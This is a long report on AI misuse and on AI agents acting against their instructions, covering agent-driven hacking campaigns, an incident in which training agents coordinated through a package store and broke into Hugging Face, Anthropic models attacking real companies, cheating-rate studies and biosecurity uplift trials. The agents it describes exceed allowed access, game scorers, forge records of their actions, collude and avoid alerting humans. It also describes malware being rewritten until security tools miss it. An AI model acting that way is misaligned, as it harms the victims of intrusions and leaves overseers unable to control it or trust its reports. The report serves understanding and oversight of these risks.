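In the most extensive hacking case, a group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. AI agents watched for signs that security software had recognised the group's programs, then rewrote the programs until the software no longer recognised them. Human operators stepped in mostly to improve the agents' instructions.

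Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, worked on a similar scale. They broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also spent about 34 hours extracting access credentials for more than 40 companies, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed that they could control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but extortionists' claims are unreliable without proof.

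Some of the actors were much smaller. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month, and a lone activist who targeted European political parties. Anthropic believes that campaigns like the activist's would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an expert judgement, since nobody ran the same campaign without AI.

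In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the operation, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. The agents did what their users wanted, but they needed considerable autonomy to do it.

Abuse by governments is harder to measure. Anthropic found state propaganda institutions among its users, as well as people building surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents. The harm from such a system depends on what the government does to the people the system identifies, and an AI company cannot track that.

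### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a less dramatic picture. This Anthropic study covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers didn't choose the accounts for being remarkable, but they needed enough detail about each one to classify what its user had done, so the accounts are not a random sample of malicious users, let alone of hackers in general.

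Most of these people, about 69%, used AI to help develop tools, mainly malicious software, before an attack. Only 54 of them, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. In the September cases, by contrast, agents often ran the whole operation. Those cases are later, and Anthropic selected them for novelty, so they may be a better guide to what the most advanced attackers can do than to what most attackers do.

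However, the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They scored each account out of 100 by adding together how threatening the user was, how much the model had contributed, and how much damage had resulted or could have. The researchers say better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also measures how worrying a case is, not whether the attack succeeded, so we can't conclude that successful attacks rose by the same proportion.

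The study also offers limited evidence that AI lets unskilled people do skilled damage. The correlation between a user's technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The correlation should be much stronger if only experts could get dangerous help from AI. But the company assigned these scores to people it had caught, so they don't directly show that beginners succeeded.

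One campaign received the maximum score of 100. In 2025 suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into several, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). Guru and colleagues found that dozens of medium-risk users had each used at least as wide a range of techniques as the hackers. The hackers' campaign differed because an AI agent linked the stages of the attack and decided for itself what to do next.

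### The attack on Taiwan's government

Account bans like Anthropic's can't stop people who run openly available models on their own machines. In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an attack on a government in Asia that used models run this way. The victim was Taiwan, and its Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the incident, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026).

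The attack lasted four days in early July. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026) reports that as many as eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, looked for weaknesses and changed tactics when blocked. They compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Financial Times reported that the hackers were suspected to be Chinese, though OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* notes that Dream blamed no specific group.

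Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, though several headlines called it fully autonomous. The agents could adapt without human help during the operation, but people had built the system and tuned it carefully beforehand. Dream stresses that this took much more than running a model.

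Accounts of the damage also differ. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reports that the agents moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, Dream describes the agents scanning those organisations for weaknesses, which by itself would not have given them access.

Hackers had used an AI agent to break into a government before the Taiwan case. The security company Trend Micro tracked a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies in nine days around the new year, with an agent's support. The Taiwan case stands out because the agents needed so little help once they had started, though they took less than 1% as many records as the Russian-linked group did from the North African agency.

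### Software flaws and the defenders

AI can help people find flaws in software, as the two undergraduates' system suggests, but finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to more break-ins. Anyone can use AI to look for flaws, including the software's maker, and a discovery improves security if the maker fixes the flaw before criminals use it.

The number of newly discovered flaws is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and so is the share that attackers exploit. As a hypothetical example, if researchers recorded 40,000 flaws one year and 80,000 the next, and attackers exploited 1% of them each year, the share would stay the same but the number of exploited flaws would double from 400 to 800.

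AI also helps defenders in other ways. Anthropic gives security professionals it has vetted access to abilities that it blocks for other customers. It also studies what its strongest model can do as a hacking tool before general release, so that it can prepare safeguards. But the Russian case suggests that one old defence is becoming less effective. Security companies used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their programs, because skilled people needed time to write new ones. When AI agents rewrite the programs, that delay may shrink to almost nothing.

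### What AI added

None of these totals measures how much harm AI caused. That harm is the difference between what criminals did with AI and what they would have done without it, and police statistics don't include the latter. If a gang replaces its human writers with a chatbot and steals as much as before, police will count the thefts as millions of dollars of AI-enabled fraud, even though AI made no difference to the victims.

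Losses reported to the FBI doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, to $20.9 billion in 2025, but that rise by itself is poor evidence that AI increased losses. Losses had grown faster before chatbots were widely available, by about 57% a year between 2020, when they were $4.2 billion, and 2022, compared with about 27% a year afterwards. The slower growth doesn't prove that AI had no effect, because the pandemic had pushed people online and might have made the earlier years exceptional.

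A fairer test would compare similar criminals over the same period. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gang stole $2 million in the year before it bought AI tools and $3 million in the year after, while a similar gang that bought none went from $2 million to $2.8 million. If the first gang's thefts would otherwise have grown as fast as the second's, AI added $200,000 of the $1 million increase. Chainalysis has some of the data for this comparison, since it can see when a scammer pays an AI vendor and how much the scammer takes before and after.

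Bans could provide another test. If an offender's thefts depend mostly on AI, he should steal less for a while after losing access to a model, unless he switches to another one. Researchers could also send volunteers simulated scams, some written by people alone and others with AI, and count how many succeed. That would isolate AI's effect on persuasion but miss its effect on how many victims a gang can handle.

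All these methods would leave out the crimes that AI prevented. When a bank's software blocks a fraudulent payment, the customer has no loss to report. A full comparison would subtract what AI saves potential victims from what it adds to criminals' takings, and the result could differ by crime.

### From frequent harm to rare disasters

People are doing harm with AI every day, and the hackers in the more serious cases are becoming more ambitious. Society has recovered from nearly all of this harm so far, but victims often do not. They cannot take back a stolen identity record once criminals have copied it. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and secured $679 million, 58% of the money at stake in those cases but only about 3% of all reported losses. Its agents also contacted 3,780 people who were being drawn into cryptocurrency frauds and referred 38 of them for suicide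 intervention.

The scale of fraud suggests that financial losses alone don't define a catastrophe. If the estimate of $442 billion is right, fraud of every kind already costs the world as much each year as the "hundreds of billions" that Amodei fears from a botnet. The world can absorb these losses because they fall on millions of people at different times, while banks, power companies and hospitals keep running. A botnet that did as much damage in a week might stop all these services at once.

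A few years without a catastrophe from AI misuse are only weak evidence that the risk is low, as is also true of an AI takeover. If misuse had a 10% chance each year of killing many thousands of people, there would still be a 66% chance of getting through four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT appeared, without such an event. If the risk were 1% a year, that chance would be 96%. Four years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower risk by a factor of only about one and a half. Even this overstates the evidence, because it assumes the chatbots of 2023 were as dangerous as the agents of 2026.

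Frequent small harms are a useful guide to large ones when the same process produces both. This is partly true of hacking. A group that can steal a power company's records has some of the skills it would need to cut off the power, so a rise in serious break-ins is a reason to expect worse ones. Fraud is different because swindlers can't take more than their victims own or can borrow, and they need those victims to keep earning. Biological attacks and seizures of power require different skills from fraud and face different obstacles, so fraud statistics are almost no help in judging how likely they are.

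## How far do AI agents act against instructions?

An AI agent that steals data for a criminal is following instructions, but other agents have broken into computers that nobody told them to attack. The worst known cases happened during AI companies' own tests. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI gives its version of events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

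### From a missing file to a break-in

On 8 May 2026, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. After trying for a long time, it attacked a shared store of software packages, one of the few tools it could reach, to try to get online. The attack failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file, guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the same store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used it to reach the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but agents continued to misuse the store in June.

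By late June the trouble had spread from training to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI ran the test without the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. On 26 June agents taking the test gave themselves administrator control of the package store.

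A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The employees on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store. This time responders found an administrator account that no employee had authorised. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. The staff on call had seen the message board on 27 June, but the managers responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand what it meant. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July with a freshly wiped store.

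Agents were back on the internet in the early hours of 8 July. That evening one of them, stuck on an impossible task, started a new message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting there. On 10 July agents found login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used these to break into the company's systems. They went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the ones coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

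OpenAI still didn't know its agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a new alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own research computers. While investigating, the staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

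### What the agents were after

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

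The agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and had concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that got its flag the wrong way. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the flags they had calculated. Until these findings came out, journalists generally thought the agents had wanted to steal the answers, as the newsletter Platformer acknowledges in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

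These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could read it. The investigators used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing each agent more than one motive. The system classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 66 as wanting shared credentials or computers more generally, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

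Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Imitation may be part of the reason. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents readily copy a cheat they have seen. At least one agent refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing, but none did.

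The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in this, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries in which an agent seems to run one command while running another. All the forgeries the investigators found were small trials. The agents' written reasoning mentioned fooling the automated scorer and hardly ever mentioned fooling people.

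The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI controlled which records they could see and could remove confidential details from the published account. It also limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the early signs in May and most of the break-in at OpenAI itself. The inquiry didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse given the chance. The investigators couldn't run the main model. There was far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in the analysis but cannot rule out that the model misled them.

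The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable despite this, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found nearly all of those agents in their records. Claims that something was rare, such as the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, are weaker, because a search that misses cases makes them look rarer than they were.

### Disobedient agents or careless people

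One reading of these events is that the agents were misaligned. Their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and nobody asked them to talk to one another, attack an outside company or forge records. This reading explains why agents carried on after writing that the attack was out of bounds, and why they kept working on ways to cheat after they had the answers.

It also fits what OpenAI found when it reviewed the research model's training. Cheating became more common as training went on, because it earned rewards. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time from there, and the training process rewarded it.

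The other reading is that people were at fault. OpenAI switched off safeguards, set tasks that nobody could complete, connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service and let the run continue after an alert. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the incident more of a containment story than an attacker story, and he repeats this view in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. This reading explains why the attack happened in this test and why it went on for so long. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

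OpenAI's later experiments also support this reading. When it gave its models the instructions and software that surround them in its products, their tendency to break into nearby systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both results come from OpenAI itself, and the outside investigators did not check them.

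Each explanation is incomplete. Without a tendency to cheat, agents given impossible tasks would have failed them. But the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face in July if the staff on call had stopped the run on 27 June and found out what was happening. The task prohibited other routes to the flag, so Yann LeCun is wrong to claim that the agents did exactly what their developers asked. Kapoor and Narayanan have a stronger case that known methods of control would have prevented the attack.

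Clear instructions prevent most cheating by AI agents. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. When the instructions listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models the warnings sometimes made cheating more common.

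If the fault was mainly human, companies need better containment and faster responses. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls relying on these alone a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will look for holes in any containment. She wants companies to train models that are not inclined to cheat. OpenAI says it is working on both approaches.

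### Other companies' agents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had asked Claude to break into fictional companies and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

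Three different models were involved:

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious software package in a public library, from which 15 real systems installed it | Wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
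| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 took the date on the systems, which was in 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the scene. The date was correct.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is fair for the research model, which had good reason to think it was attacking a simulation and stopped when it learned otherwise. The view is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which kept going. Anthropic also points out that its newest model behaved best, but warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

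There are probably more cases that nobody has found. The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported on 5 August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the Meta case alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

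These incidents all came to light after METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information. METR also collected cases in which agents clearly and deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now lists 44. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took some step to deceive. In five, the deception could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine checks could have caught every case. The forged transcript entries in July suggest routine checks may not always be enough.

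The complaint about entrapment mostly doesn't apply to these cases, because METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. METR believes most of the public cases happened during real use. But the list can't show how common such behaviour is, or which company has the worst agents. Anthropic's publications supplied 21 of the cases, perhaps only because it publishes more.

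### How often agents cheat

The best evidence on rates comes from tests that give many models the same tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates for four of them, ranging from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

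The security start-up Gray Swan measures cheating on more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

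"Cheating" here includes fairly mundane behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. If the 0.8% rate held for everyday work, a company that gave its agents 10,000 tasks a day would have 80 cases of cheating a day.

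Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across models, which is encouraging because it suggests that AI can become more capable without cheating often. The seven lowest rates all came from models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most embarrassing incidents, and both have said they are working on the problem. Some models can recognise a test, so low rates from the most capable models weaken the case for fearing misaligned AI only if the rates stay low when the models don't detect a test.

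However, AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the winning model, made unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than two older OpenAI models when its hacking filters were off. GPT-6.2 Astra may be better behaved, but a model could also behave well in office work and badly in hacking, where misbehaviour does the most damage.

### From cheating to seeking power

An agent that cheats on a task needs other people's computers only until it has secured its score. An agent that sought power would keep access, money or copies of itself even when they no longer helped with the task, and would try to stop people from taking them away. The two can look identical for days because both can use control of a network.

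The July agents collected passwords and administrator accounts, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but the purpose of their test was to break into things. They also showed little interest in their own survival. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to crash them or make them fail, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

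These sacrifices are poor evidence of self-preservation, but they also don't fit the idea that each agent was only trying to raise its own score. OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training that rewarded models for working together. A group's project can outlast any of its members. One agent that was running low on its computing budget passed its notes to a new agent with the same task, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

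Cotra was more alarmed after the investigation than before it. In a passage quoted by Platformer, she wrote that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She compared the July agents with the ordinary cheating of about six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. They went much further in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She believes another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", meaning AI that keeps running secretly on a company's computers without permission. Such agents could recruit newer and stronger models, weaken the systems that monitor them and gradually take over the company's AI research. By then, she suggests, governments and armed forces might depend on the same models. She expects the best agents to be capable of setting up a rogue deployment by about the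 end of February 2027.

The 50% figure is an estimate of how far the agents have come, not a probability, so someone could accept it and still expect the second half to take decades. The second half may also be harder, because the agents would have to survive a determined effort to remove them. METR judged that the agents in its catalogue were far from able to do so, though most of those cases are older than the July attack. Hugging Face got rid of the intruders within days, and OpenAI's agents stopped when something shut them down. They also coordinated less well than might be expected of so many agents. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

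Other facts support Cotra. The July agents hardly tried to hide from people, so it isn't very reassuring that they failed. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. Agents also took full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer also quotes, points out that the public evidence doesn't rule out a rogue deployment after that, though he doubts there was one. Amodei's forecast of a swarm that takes over the internet also draws on the July incident. Cotra saw more of the evidence than almost anyone outside OpenAI, and her forecast about the first step seems plausible, but her route from there to a takeover depends on a series of further failures, none of which has happened yet.

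If researchers found agents keeping or hiding access that no longer helped any of them to score, that would close most of the gap between cheating and seeking power. They could test for this by giving the July model a task, awarding it full marks, telling it that the work was over and leaving stolen passwords within its reach. The model would have to believe that the situation was real. If it ignored the passwords, the attack would look like an extreme case of cheating. If it stored them for later agents and hid this from its overseers, cheating would no longer adequately describe its behaviour.

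Outsiders can't currently run such a test, because OpenAI has shut the model down and restricted access to it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models behind serious incidents, and to see whether the behaviour disappears when developers leave out parts of the training data. A full account of what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July would also help, because it could reveal a hidden program designed to survive a clean-up, which would be close to the finding Cotra fears.

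### The damage so far

People using AI have done far more damage than agents acting against instructions. The July agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. By contrast, the Russian-linked hackers took more than 300,000 identity records from one government agency, and victims who mentioned AI in their complaints to the FBI lost $893 million in 2025. A hypothetical $50 million cleanup of the Hugging Face attack would equal about 6% of those losses.

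The totals differ partly because many thousands of criminals worked throughout the year, whereas the agents were inside Hugging Face for less than three days. The agents' task also limited the damage, because it did not require them to sell data, demand a ransom or switch anything off. One agent held a key that would have let it delete Hugging Face's running servers, but left them alone because of the "huge ethical risks". A criminal gang could have used that key for blackmail. The other agents may have held back less for ethical reasons than because deleting servers would not have improved their scores. A future agent may be given a task that it can do better by disabling somebody else's computers.

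## Could deliberate misuse end or permanently cripple civilisation?

To do civilisation permanent damage on purpose, a person or group would have to kill nearly everyone, destroy something the survivors could never rebuild, or take power in a way nobody could undo. People who fear this mostly worry about an engineered pandemic, attacks on power grids and other infrastructure, or a coup that relies on AI.

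### An engineered pandemic

Few people have ever tried to kill at random with biological weapons, and the best-known attackers had unusual advantages. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed, and it turned to nerve gas. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. Anthrax doesn't pass from person to person, so the letters could not have started a pandemic.

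How much AI helps attackers depends on who they are. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of practical skill still holds them back. An organised group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills and equipment. States gain less in relative terms because they already employ experts, but a small improvement to a well-equipped weapons programme could matter more than a large one to an amateur. Insiders, like the army scientist, can get around the checks that stop everyone else.

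Most of the evidence concerns novices. AI has the book knowledge. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The AI alone often scored higher than novices using it.

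Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of AI assistance with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together imitate the making of a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters off. Neither group received training in the tasks.

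Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

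*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates the trial's apparent lesson that knowledge can't replace practical skill. In one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have planned correctly, but only 12 of them succeeded. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a workable plan, which raises the success rate among those with a good plan from 21% to 41%. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so good advice wouldn't necessarily give everyone a 41% chance. But bad advice from the AI was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on would-be attackers' inexperience for safety, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic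 laboratory skills.

Nobody has published a laboratory trial of the same size with 2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small written test of whether the company's new model, Beam, would help a novice plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. An expert scored nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users at zero. Twenty people are too few to rule out a real difference, and a written plan doesn't show what anyone could do in a laboratory.

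### The thresholds companies use

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous biological ability and add safeguards when a model reaches them. Anthropic has two. A model at "CB-1" could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a model at "CB-2" could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly distinguished between helping novices create known threats and helping experts create new ones.

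Anthropic judges that its strongest models have reached the first threshold but not the second. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the November results for its successor, Mythos 5.2, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that without the model, experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports, and most of the experts said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Yet no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reading the literature but bad at judging which ideas were new or important. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the second threshold, CB-2, but doubts that this method would show in advance when a model will reach it.

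The judgement also rests on very few people. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's assessment of the previous model may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons.

Anthropic has blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder (2026) counts five such cases in *Anthropic report*. The phrase "could support" leaves open whether any of the scientists wanted a weapon. But they were trained, whereas the largest laboratory trial studied novices.

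Refusals and account bans can't stop people who run downloaded models. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, therefore treats refusals as a way to buy time. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues for using that time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks early, speed up vaccines and improve protective equipment. Most of these measures would also help against natural diseases. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) also argues for several layers of defence, now that scientists have used AI to produce new viruses.

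### When many people could do it

More uplift doesn't raise the danger in proportion, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and luck. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Even so, a rare motive becomes dangerous when enough people have the means. Suppose *n* people are capable of an attack, and each has a chance *p* of attempting one in a given year. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one attempt is:

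1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table takes *p* as 1 in 100,000. The last column also assumes that 1% of attempts succeed. Both figures are invented.

| Capable people | Chance of at least one attempt a year | Chance of at least one success a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 10% |

With 100,000 capable people, an attempt in any given year is more likely than not, but the chance of a successful attempt that year is still one in a hundred. The success rate could also rise, because AI that increases the number of attackers would probably make each one more competent.

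History sets a rough upper limit on these numbers. There is no public evidence that anyone has tried to start a pandemic in the past 25 years. If the world had averaged one attempt every eight years, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been only about 4%, so the true rate has probably been lower (unless some attempts failed unnoticed). But very few people had the skill during that period. If AI makes a hundred times as many people capable, the historical record is much less reassuring.

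The 63% figure also depends on the assumption that people act independently. If all 100,000 belonged to one movement and acted only on its leader's orders, and the leader had a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the order, the chance of an attempt would also be 1 in 100,000, but everyone would take part at once. Real attackers fall somewhere between these extremes, because they copy one another and react to the same wars and grievances. The value of *p* also varies from person to person, which is why Amodei worries about AI giving the skill to people with less to lose than trained virologists.

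The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this kind of reasoning into a general theory in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if scientists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Some tiny fraction of humanity would have used it, and cities might have become impossible. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has far better policing and international government than it has now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could still recover from a catastrophe of that size.

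Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that such a technology exists, and the laboratory trials suggest that AI had not turned biology into one by mid-2025. His hypothesis also depends on defence failing to keep up. If governments can detect a new disease in days and make a vaccine in weeks, there might be no devastation even if far more people had the means to attack. One remedy he considers, watching everyone on Earth closely enough to stop attacks in preparation, would also be extremely useful to a dictator.

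### How hard it would be to kill everyone

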